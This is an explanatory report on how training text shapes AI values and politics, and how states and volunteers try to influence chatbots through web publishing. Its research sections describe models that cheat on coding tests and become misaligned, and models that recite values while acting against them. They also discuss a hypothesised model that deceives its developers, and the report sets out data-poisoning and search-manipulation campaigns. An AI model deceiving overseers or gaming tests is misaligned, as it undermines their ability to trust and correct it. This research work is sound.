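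The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The one that trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution better and chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Adding the comments late did not improve choices in the dilemmas, and the gap between early and late was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a smaller model trained on less text. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

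Most of the early advantage on the dilemmas was lost unless post-training used sample answers written in the same voice as the comments, rather than ordinary ones. Minder and colleagues explain that post-training has to connect the assistant to the character the model has already learned. They have not yet tested whether the connection survives reinforcement learning.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who found that late documents worked nearly as well as early ones. When 500 million tokens of positive documents were added in a short final stage, the finished model chose the misaligned action 14% of the time, compared with 12% when about ten times as many tokens were spread throughout training. The obvious difference is that their test questions closely resembled the documents, while the dilemmas did not resemble the comments. Late documents may be enough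 to teach a model what to do in familiar situations, while values that it applies more widely may require earlier ones. This is only a reasonable guess, because there were so few training runs and the later study used only two sizes of model.

### Why long stories did worse than plain descriptions

Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, also tested long fiction. One collection came from Hyperstition, a project that mass-produces hopeful stories to train models on. *Special Persona Training*, a progress report from the project, describes 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each about angelic beings who always help people, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. Telling a model that it was one of these beings was meant to bypass everything it had read about AI.

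The report calls the results "mildly positive". When told that it was one of the beings, the model chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary baseline model. But Geodesic had trained this model on filtered text, and filtering alone cut the rate from 45% to 31%, so it is unclear how much the stories added. A second collection, made up of old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, also did much worse than the direct documents.

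Geodesic's main explanation is that fiction contains little direct description of how an AI should behave, because most of the words describe plot, scenery and other characters. Based on the published totals, the direct documents averaged about 550 words, the angel stories about 9,000, and the rewritten novels more than 120,000. The direct documents also described the same situations as the test, which may matter just as much.

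Anthropic's success suggests that fiction can work when it is dense with relevant material. Its stories averaged only about 1,900 words, and many of those words described how the AI thought through a decision. *Special Persona Training* reaches a similar conclusion and now favours simple, repetitive messages over literary ones. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing short and long stories with the same total number of words about an AI's choices.

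### Models that recite values without acting on them

Surveys can record the approved opinion without showing what people will do, and a model's answers can similarly fail to show how it will act. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about an AI that follows a fair-minded charter, and others on documents about an AI that picks the cheapest crew. The largest model had about 110 billion parameters and was trained on 190 million tokens of these documents.

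The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time. The documents had determined which rule the model followed, since the training examples fit both.

Next, the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the right answer was the cheapest crew even when the charter forbade it. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described the rules correctly and expressed a preference for them over profit. The same thing happened in reverse, though less strongly, to the model trained on text about low prices.

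The documents also did little to teach rules that the model never practised. In one experiment, the practice examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter raised obedience to the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. These gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. The task was artificial, and most versions were trained only once. Baines and colleagues also expect that companies have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

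Models that learn to pass coding tests by cheating often become misaligned in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to change what a model associates with such cheating by training a 70-billion-parameter model on 56,000 documents that described it as a useful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards the model defended this view even in debate. But when it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was allowed prevented this misalignment.

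A different set of documents, which said that AI systems that cheat on tests also tend to judge actions by their consequences, worked as intended. The model had not made this link before, but after it learned to cheat, it reasoned more in terms of consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, at least in the one model and at the scale they tested. If that is right, undoing the effect of decades of stories about dangerous machines may be difficult, although the positive documents in *Alignment Pretraining* did overcome whatever that paper's model had learned from ordinary text.

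### How the results could fit together

| Experiment | Added text | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Short documents about AI choices | General, with some safety examples | Large effect on similar questions |
| OpenAI | The same kind of documents | Reasoning, with no safety training | Small effect on similar questions, no consistent effect elsewhere |
| Anthropic | Constitution documents and short stories | Chat samples, then harmlessness training in some runs | Large effect on blackmail, which the stories did not cover |
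| Minder and colleagues | Comments based on a constitution | Sample answers in the same voice | Large effect on new dilemmas if early |
| Baines and colleagues | Documents about a charter | Practice on one task | Large effect until 2% of examples disagreed |

The first two results hardly conflict. OpenAI found an effect on questions close to the documents, which is where the earlier study had looked, and then tested questions less closely related to them. It is harder to explain why Anthropic and Minder's team found effects far from their documents when OpenAI did not.

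Differences in later training probably explain much of why the results differ. In the trading experiment, documents mattered when the practice examples were ambiguous and lost most of their influence when a few examples contradicted them. The documents seem to act as a tie-breaker between lessons that the later training leaves open. Anthropic's later training supported the documents, and Minder's team found that matching sample answers were essential. OpenAI's later training taught mathematics and coding, which did little to strengthen any leaning the documents had left.

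The documents' content may also matter. Constitution documents describe one character and its reasons, and later training teaches the model to be that character. The documents OpenAI used describe many AI systems in separate incidents, so a model could learn how those systems behaved without learning anything about itself.

The amount of text looks less important. Anthropic saw an improvement with 14 million tokens of stories, while OpenAI used 340 million tokens of documents and saw no consistent improvement in its realistic tests. Model size doesn't explain much either, since Anthropic's models were commercial and Minder's were tiny. The stage of training is harder to rule out, because OpenAI did not try adding its documents earlier.

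These explanations are tentative because the experiments differed in several ways at once. The best way to tell them apart would be to repeat OpenAI's test with ordinary safety training, and then again with constitution documents. If results on the realistic tests improved in the first repeat, the original test was missing the later training, and if they improved only in the second, it was missing the right content.

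### Could capable models come to distrust their makers?

All these methods could backfire if a model realised what its developers were doing. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online post, points out that the added documents are fabricated and that nothing else in the training data refers to them. Language models are good at working out where a text came from, so a capable one might notice that it had read millions of invented accounts of well-behaved AI. It would also have read real discussions of how to control AI systems. Both facts fit a familiar story in which a child discovers that its parents raised it on a false picture of the world, and rebels. A model that took on the child's role might deceive its developers while appearing to behave well.

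People who replied to the post found this unconvincing. They pointed out that there is no direct evidence for it, and that a model without good early examples might resent later safety training even more. During pretraining a model probably has little awareness of its own situation. By the time it has more, it will have read synthetic text written for many purposes, such as teaching it mathematics, and may have no reason to single out the stories about AI. The post's author answers that stories about how AI behaves, unlike mathematics exercises, are meant to change a model's picture of the world.

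The best available evidence is about false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents at a time. Each set supported one falsehood, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. The model used the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven. Such beliefs generally survived several turns of counterargument from another model.

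The researchers also varied how trustworthy the documents looked. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. Documents with obvious signs of fabrication, such as unfilled placeholders for names, became more effective after revision, but mainly when the revision made them clearer and more consistent rather than more realistic. This is evidence against the idea that current models discount a text because it looks artificial.

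Some falsehoods took hold less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied it in physics problems but could spot the mistake when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues could also distinguish such beliefs from real knowledge by examining the model's internal activity. The post's author suggests that more capable models, with a firmer picture of the world, might come to treat invented accounts of good AI the same way. The experiment used about 20 million tokens for each falsehood, while *Alignment Pretraining* drew on a collection of 11 billion, so it is weak evidence of how a model would react to fabrication on that scale.

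*Shallow Beliefs* shows that added documents can backfire. Jose and Stastny suggest that their documents strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and misconduct, and that this outweighed the intended reassurance. They do not attribute the backfire to distrust.

Both sides in the discussion agree on the easy precaution of telling the model that the stories are synthetic and why it is reading them. Anthropic's stories were plainly fictional, so they made few false claims about the world for a model to discover. Developers could test the precaution by training two copies of a capable model on the same stories, one with an explanation and one without, and then showing both how they had been trained. If only the copy without the explanation began to hide things from its developers, that would be the first direct evidence for the objection.

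## Whether outsiders can change deployed models by publishing text

Before a story posted online can change a deployed model, it has to be collected by a web crawl, pass the developer's filters and still affect the model after post-training. The best evidence that published text can do this comes from state media, whose publishers were probably not thinking about language models. Deliberate attempts to influence models seem to have had less effect, and mostly through the models' web searches rather than their training.

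### Training and search

Published text used in training slightly changes the model's adjustable numbers, and the change lasts as long as the developer keeps that model in use. Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question. The software adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. This doesn't change the model's numbers, so a page stops affecting answers once it disappears from the search results.

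Text published after a model's training has ended cannot affect that model through training, but it can reach the model's answers through search within days. Search has a much narrower effect than training. A page about a Ukrainian village comes up when someone asks about the village, and it does not affect whether the model deceives the next user. Anyone who wants to change a model's values, rather than what it reports on some subject, therefore needs to get text into training.

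### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most thorough study of the training route. It focuses on China's state-coordinated media, meaning news that the government scripts or curates, whether or not it is labeled as such. The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

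They then searched for this text in the nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus made from web pages. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article that human readers generally suspected copying. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

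Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have collected most of the text.

The matches also outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison is a little unfair because it counts copies of state media anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

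Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers tested indirectly whether it included state-coordinated media. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of that media and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, so this is good evidence that the phrases were in it.

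Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model originally trained on little Chinese text, and then trained it to answer questions. After pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a smaller effect, as did a random sample of Chinese web pages.

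When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that "China is a democratic country".

This experiment probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve. The articles came at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have the most influence, and a propagandist cannot control the order of the training data.

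Commercial models nevertheless behave as we would expect from this kind of training. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 53%, about chance. Larger models showed a bigger difference, and questions from real ChatGPT users gave similar results.

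Finally, the researchers looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the people who speak their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, the answers in the two languages were similar, or the local one was slightly more critical. The models in the paper were obsolete by the time it appeared, so the team repeated the work on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, in Good Authority, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

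Waight and colleagues think this influence was probably unintended. Governments were trying to control what their own citizens read, and the models learned from the resulting text. The researchers have no evidence that any government has deliberately tried to influence models this way, though they expect some to try now.

### Other explanations for the slant

The researchers acknowledge that none of the six studies is conclusive alone. Chinese-language text might be friendlier to China simply because most people who write in Chinese live there. The random web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable to China's government, which fits this explanation. But several commercial models were also friendlier to Russia and North Korea when answering in Chinese, and showed no such preference for Britain or the United States. State media and censorship can explain the friendliness to North Korea more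 easily than ordinary patriotism can.

Post-training could also be responsible. Developers may do more to teach balanced answers in English than in Turkmen, and some of the least free countries have languages with little text online. But when the researchers asked about China and the United States in the same 37 languages, they did not find the link with press freedom. A general weakness in smaller languages should have affected those answers too.

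It is harder to separate the effects of what governments publish from the effects of what they suppress. If censors remove most criticism of a leader, a model trained on what remains will probably favour that leader even without any scripted articles. The distinction matters to anyone hoping to copy the effect, because a volunteer can add text to the web but cannot silence everyone who disagrees.

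The studies also measured opinions about governments, which are different from a model's own values. A model that calls China a democracy is not necessarily more likely to lie to its user or sabotage a task. In the trading experiment described earlier, a model could recite its charter correctly while breaking it. The *Nature* results therefore show that published text can shift a model's political claims, but they only weakly support the hope that stories about kind machines would make models kinder.

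### The Pravda network

The best-known deliberate attempt to influence chatbots is a Moscow-based network of websites named Pravda, the Russian word for "truth". According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it has about 150 sites, which copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), a report for the news-rating company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez count 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024.

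Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. According to traffic data cited by The Decoder, a technology news site, one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. One explanation is that the articles are meant for AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". Another possible explanation is that the network's managers want to impress their funders with the number of articles when they request money.

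Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network, and the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in a Harvard journal, criticises the audit for using obscure questions and not publishing all of them. It put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. About 30 other answers linked to a Pravda site without supporting a false claim with it, and many of these warned that the claim was unverified or came from a known source of disinformation.

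Nearly all the links appeared in answers to very specific questions, such as those about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. The reply therefore attributes the links to data voids, meaning subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If hardly anyone else has written about an alleged laboratory, a search will find the site that invented it.

This is good evidence that the network had not generally changed what chatbots say about the war, at least in English. It is much weaker evidence that nobody was manipulating the answers, because a sensible propagandist would target data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources.

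Researchers have since run larger audits. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), by the political scientists Greene and Shapiro, describes one that used thousands of automatically generated questions, some drawn from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos ran an audit using claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, covers subjects chosen for their near-absence from mainstream coverage.

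| Audit | Answers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 416 | 5% supported a false claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | nearly 90,000 | under 10% matched Kremlin narratives, even on questions drawn from propaganda |
| Demos | 3,000 | about one in six supported the organisation's claims |
| GDI | 256 | about 70% repeated a false or contested claim |

The results differ mainly because the questions were different. GDI's figure also includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and the French model Mistral Large did so in about 34%.

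One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI maintains that it had not. Claude attributed the claim of capture to the Russian Defence Ministry and noted that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral answered the question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during that year's Latvian election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids don't fully explain the citations. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that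 operate openly. Years of ordinary broadcasting and publishing in Russian had apparently given Moscow far more influence over search results than its covert network had.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns search. In the Latvian study, the answers were usually accurate and citations did not increase before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to how assistants choose sources rather than to a coordinated campaign.

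The network's content could still enter training data indirectly, through sites that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A link alone contains much less propaganda than a paragraph would, but if an editor has also copied a claim from the linked page into the article, a filter set to accept Wikipedia will probably let it through.

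### Governments that pay to influence chatbots

Israel's government has explicitly sought to influence GPT's answers by publishing websites. In September 2025 Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, registered in the United States as an agent of the Israeli foreign ministry. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) describes a national media campaign against antisemitism, aimed mostly at young people and meant to get at least 50 million views a month. His contract, which Responsible Statecraft values at $6 million, also calls for websites "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

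Parscale confirmed that the websites were meant to influence ChatGPT and Claude and defended the work as transparent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. The total does not show how much money was spent on chatbots. The Intercept (2026) later traced millions of dollars in related payments to other companies, including one that ran a mass texting campaign.

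In August 2026 journalists reported on another part of Israel's effort, the Hanover Institute, which presented itself as an American research institute. It had published 124 reports in nine days on subjects such as Gaza and antisemitism. Wullman (2026), in *124 reports in nine days*, describes it as a fake think tank that used technology designed to get chatbots to cite its work. Arab News' *How Israel is trying to shape what AI tells users about Gaza* (2026) draws on documents about the campaign that Politico obtained.

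Even if each of the 124 reports ran to 5,000 words, together they would come to less than a million tokens. That is far too little to have much effect in a training corpus of trillions of tokens, so the institute could reasonably have hoped to influence answers only through search.

The results so far seem poor. In Wullman's Hebrew article on the campaign (2026), officials concede that Israel has spent millions and achieved little. Israel's standing with Americans has also continued to fall, but this is weak evidence about the chatbots, since the war affected opinion far more than any website could. A better test would be to ask the same chatbots the same questions with and without the sponsored sites in their search results. That would measure the effect on their answers, but not whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

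GDI tried something similar with Russian sites. It gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers whose searches drew on them fell from 30 out of 34 to 1. But the number that agreed with the Russian claim hardly changed, from 10 without the list to 13 with it. Perhaps the same claims had already spread to sites outside the list, as content from Chinese state media had. The sample is tiny, though.

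### Five thousand novels about kind machines

The Hyperstition project is the clearest attempt by volunteers to change the values of AI rather than its politics. Its name refers to the idea that telling a story can help make it come true. Aaron Silverbook, who runs the project, described its aim as "dilution of pollution". He thought the internet had too many stories about treacherous machines, so the project would add many about loyal ones.

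Scott Alexander (2025) announced a $5,000 grant in *ACX Grants Results 2025* to cover the computing for about five thousand such novels. Alexander, a blogger who funds unusual projects, had once suggested the idea in a sceptical post, but "thought [he] was joking". He acknowledged in the announcement that nobody had yet worked out how to get the novels into training data.

AI models wrote the novels around borrowed plots because, according to Silverbook's report on the finished novels, models that invented their own plots were bad at stopping at the right point. About 2,000 plots came from summaries of popular out-of-copyright books, and the other 3,000 came from an online collection of plot summaries. The software also added three random storytelling clichés to each plot. Including the later stories about angelic beings, the project produced about a billion tokens. The $5,000 covered only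 part of the cost, and Silverbook called it "a useful drop in the bucket".

No developer is publicly known to have trained a released model on any of this material. Silverbook wrote that "some lab folks" were experimenting with the novels, but did not say who they were. Geodesic Research, which tested both collections, is a research group and does not run a commercial chatbot.

Silverbook could test whether commercial models complete distinctive sentences from the novels, as Waight and colleagues did with state media. Success would be evidence that a model had trained on the novels, but failure would not prove much, because models mostly memorise text that they see many times.

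### The dilution sum

A billion tokens would be a small share of a training corpus, since these corpora contain trillions. The table shows that share for Olmo 3's pretraining data, CulturaX, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a reasonable size to assume for a large commercial model.

| Corpus | Share made up by a billion tokens | Tokens needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining (5.9 trillion) | 0.017% | 59 billion |
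| CulturaX (6.3 trillion) | 0.016% | 63 billion |
| Assumed commercial corpus (15 trillion) | 0.007% | 150 billion |

The 1% target is roughly the share of positive documents that had a large effect in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. To reach it in the largest corpus, volunteers would need about 150 times as much text as Hyperstition produced, or around a million novels. They might need even more, because Geodesic found that long stories worked less well than short, direct documents. Nobody has tested whether a share as small as 0.01% has any effect on a model's values.

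If the Pravda network's articles average 400 words, it publishes about 1.9 billion tokens a year, or 0.013% of the largest corpus.

A developer can avoid diluting documents about AI by training a model on them in a separate stage. OpenAI did this in its experiment with 340 million tokens of such documents, about a third of what Hyperstition generated. They made up all the text in that stage, whereas they would make up only 0.002% if scattered through 15 trillion tokens.

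Silverbook's original proposal compared the novels with existing fiction about AI rather than with all training data. Silverbook guessed that training data contained about a billion words of such fiction, 700 million about AI behaving badly and 300 million about AI behaving well. On those figures, adding the five thousand novels alone would mean that most of this fiction showed AI behaving well. The comparison makes some sense, because unrelated text such as recipes would not counteract a novel about a loyal robot.

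But models also learn about AI from news, research papers and online arguments. Tice and colleagues' filter for such text removed about 9% of their corpus. The same share of Olmo 3's pretraining would be about 530 billion tokens, and a billion tokens is only 0.2% of that. A keyword filter removes many harmless documents, so this comparison is too pessimistic, but Silverbook's is almost certainly too optimistic.

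### What could change the sum

Filtering could make the share much smaller or somewhat larger. Under the ranking method described earlier for Olmo 3, the filter would remove all of the billion tokens if they ranked at the bottom. If they all ranked at the top and appeared seven times, they would make up about 0.12% of the corpus, still well below 1%. Mass-produced novels with borrowed plots seem unlikely to rank at the top.

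Developers also remove duplicates, which hurts the Pravda network most because it copies nearly everything. But removing duplicates is not a complete defence. Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million matches in CulturaX even though its makers had already removed duplicates. The matching pages presumably differed enough in their advertisements, introductions and wording to look like separate documents.

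A campaign could supply a much larger share of the training text in a small language. If a corpus had only 5 billion tokens in some language, another billion would make up a sixth of the total. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence where they produce a lot of text with very consistent wording, in a language that has little training text and belongs mainly to one country. But in their experiment with Llama 2, scripted Chinese articles affected answers in English less than answers in Chinese. A campaign in Estonian might therefore change a model's answers in Estonian but have little effect on its answers in other languages.

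It is also easier to influence a model on subjects that little has been written about. Small amounts of planted text can sometimes have narrow effects on a model, so a campaign may work even if its text is a tiny share of the corpus. But people have been writing for decades about how an AI should behave, which makes that subject harder to influence.

The stories about angelic beings were a clever way around this, because Geodesic planned to represent the beings with a new token that appeared nowhere in the original training data. But only a developer can add a token to a model, so an outsider who publishes the stories gets none of the benefit.

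Post-training can undo what a model learned from earlier text, as a few contrary examples did in the trading experiment. Yet political slant in Chinese survived the post-training of several commercial models. Their developers may not have noticed it, or may not have tried hard to remove it. They are much more likely to notice a change in whether a model helps with a cyberattack or deceives its users, because they test for that before every release.

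Rival campaigns could cancel each other out. Anyone can generate novels about cruel machines as cheaply as Silverbook generated novels about kind ones, and many people will keep writing about dangerous AI because they think it is dangerous. The original proposal estimated that 3,000 books would cost about $7,000. At that price, the million or so novels needed to make up 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus would cost $2 million to $3 million, less than half the value of Parscale's first contract. The true cost would probably be higher, but a government could easily afford it.

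The developer decides what goes into the training data, and this is therefore a bigger obstacle to outsiders than raising the money or writing the text. Soviet jamming cost more than the broadcasts it was meant to block, but a developer who notices a million suspicious novels can exclude the websites that host them for almost nothing.

### Who could do what

| Actor | What it controls | Most plausible effect |
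|---|---|---|
| Developers | The choice, order and weight of training text, and all post-training | Values and conduct, as far as current methods work |
| States | Media and censorship in their own languages, and money for websites | Political answers in those languages, and obscure claims that chatbots find by search |
| Publishers and large websites | Text that developers want, which they can supply or withhold | Facts and tone on the subjects they cover |
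| Volunteers | Stories and datasets that anyone may ignore | Very little, unless a developer adopts their work |

Developers have far more influence over a model than outsiders who publish text. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek gave the more favourable answer about China for 99% of their questions. Some of that difference may come from a larger share of Chinese text in its training, but its developer also works under Chinese regulation. A state that can give orders to a developer has far more influence than one that can only publish text.

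States are still the strongest outside publishers. They can keep up a consistent message for decades and suppress replies, and they usually publish their news for free. Their advantage is largest in languages they dominate and smallest in English, where they have the most competition. The evidence for this concerns politics, and no state is known to have changed how a model generally behaves towards its users.

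Publishers can influence models more than their modest ambitions suggest, partly by withdrawing their text from training data. Many independent news sites now charge readers, and some, including *The New York Times*, have gone to court to keep their work out of training data. In CulturaX, state-coordinated text appeared in 24% of documents on the most heavily copied political subject. If half of the other documents on that subject disappeared, the share would rise to 39% even if the government published nothing more. Publishers can also have a useful influence without trying to change anyone's politics. Waight and colleagues' results on how models describe national vaccine schedules suggest that public health authorities shape the answers as well.

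Volunteers who rely on the open web have the least influence. They cannot censor anyone, they have no archive that developers need, and a billion tokens of their work is a tiny share of the training data. They could have much more influence by writing something that a developer chooses to use. Anthropic saw an improvement from only 14 million tokens of stories, about as much text as a hundred novels, and a small group could write and test that much. Silverbook's project has probably contributed most by giving Geodesic something to test.

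## Who may try to shape the values of AI, and by what means

Developers can shape a model's values far more easily than governments or volunteers can, but that doesn't settle whether any of them has the right to, because a campaign can be effective without being legitimate. Soviet radio seems to have helped the police make arrests, but that doesn't count in its favour. Israel's Hanover Institute seems to have achieved little, but posing as an American research institute would have been just as dishonest if it had worked.

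A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can spread a falsehood much further than *Encounter* could, and so do more harm. But whether a campaigner acted fairly depends on the means they used and on what the audience could do about them.

### Five tests

There is no agreed standard for judging cultural campaigns. The tests below draw on old arguments about honesty and free speech, and on disputes over Cold War broadcasting. Each test faces a serious objection, so a campaign that fails one is suspect but not proven to be wrong.

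The first is that a campaign should name its sponsor, because people judge a message partly by who paid for it. Immanuel Kant went further in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that a plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only while they didn't know about it. The best objection is that secrecy protects weak speakers. A dissident who signs a leaflet may go to prison, and Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended the draft American constitution under the name Publius. That is a good reason to let authors stay anonymous, but it applies poorly to a government, which has much less to fear from its readers.

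Truthfulness matters because someone who acts on a lie serves the liar's purposes instead of their own. But a campaign can mislead without saying anything false. Conor Cruise O'Brien complained that *Encounter* was selective about which truths it softened, and a novel makes no factual claims to check. A test of truthfulness therefore has to cover the overall impression a campaign leaves, which makes the test harder to apply and easier for a censor to abuse.

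People also have some protection if they can answer back or leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. A radio listener can switch off but has little chance to answer back, and a pupil in a compulsory lesson may be able to do neither. Teaching a captive audience probably calls for stricter standards of truth and balance rather than a ban, since a ban would rule out ordinary schooling, including lessons on why slavery was wrong.

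A campaign is less dangerous when its rivals are free to speak. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who silence an opinion lose the chance to discover their mistakes, and that even true beliefs lose their meaning if nobody challenges them. But a rich campaign can drown out its rivals without silencing them, and freedom to speak is worth little to people nobody can hear. Mill's argument does not specify how much more reach one side can have before this becomes a problem.

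The last test is reciprocity, or whether the campaigner would accept everyone else doing the same. It exposes people who make an exception for themselves, but the answer depends on how they describe what they are doing. An American official in 1955 would have accepted a rule that any country may broadcast news to people whose government censors it, but not a rule that any country may broadcast political programmes into a rival's territory, though both rules would cover the same station. A fair description is one that rivals could apply without first agreeing on who is right, such as "secretly paying for magazines in other countries".

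### What the American government may not show Americans

American law has relied more on keeping the government's material meant to persuade foreigners away from American voters than on disclosure. The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorised the State Department to tell foreigners about the United States through print, radio and film. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy* (2012), the original act let members of Congress and journalists examine the material in English at the department. In 1972 Congress explicitly banned distributing it in the United States. In 1985 the Zorinsky Amendment also barred the government from spending public diplomacy money "to influence public opinion in the United States". From 1990 Americans could get the material through the national archivist, but only after a twelve-year delay.

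The internet made this ban hard to defend, because Americans could simply open Voice of America's website. Supporters of reform argued that the ban was unworkable and kept Americans from seeing what their government told foreigners. Opponents feared that the government would try more aggressively to win over its own citizens. Lydia Dennett, quoted on the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *smith-mundt modernization* page, worried that Americans might not know where the material came from.

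A law of January 2013 partly lifted the ban. The State Department and the government's broadcasters may now give their material to Americans who request it, but still may not spend money to influence American opinion. Staff guidelines from USAGM (2019), the agency that oversees Voice of America, require employees to exclude users in the United States when they pay Facebook to promote a story, although nobody breaks the law if an American comes across it anyway. Employees also need written permission before offering programmes to an outlet that reaches Americans.

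Some politicians want to restore the old ban. *Rep. Massie Introduces Bill to Protect Americans from Federally Funded Propaganda*, from the Office of Rep. Thomas Massie, announced a bill to repeal the 2013 change. Massie's *Amendment to H.R. 8595* later proposed adding the same repeal to another bill.

Congress allowed the government to do to foreigners what it would not allow at home, which looks like a plain failure of reciprocity. A reasonable defence is that voters are supposed to control their government, and they can't do so properly if it uses their taxes to manage their opinions. Foreigners don't have that role, but they have less protection than Americans because they can't vote the government out if its broadcasts mislead them.

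The restrictions also have a large gap, because they bind only the State Department and the broadcasting agency. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Defense Department had considered itself bound as well, but the current text expressly exempts every other department. The law also doesn't fit language models well. A developer could collect Voice of America articles from the open web, and its model could then repeat their claims to Americans. Under the 2019 guidelines, this would presumably count as incidental exposure, because the agency didn't target anyone.

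### Free flow against non-interference

Governments also argued about whether a country had the right to keep out foreign persuasion. Western states appealed to Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the right to receive information "regardless of frontiers". The Soviet Union appealed to sovereignty and jammed foreign broadcasts. Schenone, in *Jamming the Stations*, concluded that jamming was illegal, but that neither the telecommunications treaty nor the radio regulations provided effective sanctions. Schenone proposed a treaty amendment restricting the content of broadcasts, with further limits negotiated between pairs of countries. This would have given the jamming countries part of what they wanted.

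In December 1981 the UN General Assembly approved a declaration that favoured non-interference. It gave states a duty to abstain from "hostile propaganda" intended to interfere in another state's affairs, and a right and duty to combat false or distorted news that could be interpreted as interference. A rule like this could restrain a government that wanted to stir up a coup abroad. But a dictator could also use it against an accurate report of a massacre, because the declaration named no independent judge of what counted as distorted.

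A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982) tried to combine the two ideas for television by requiring satellite broadcasts to respect both non-intervention and everyone's right to seek and receive information. A state planning a service for another country was to notify that country, consult it if asked, and start only under an agreement. Signals that unavoidably spilled over a border fell under separate telecommunications rules. The Assembly adopted the principles by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The United States voted against them. Such resolutions do not bind states as treaties do.

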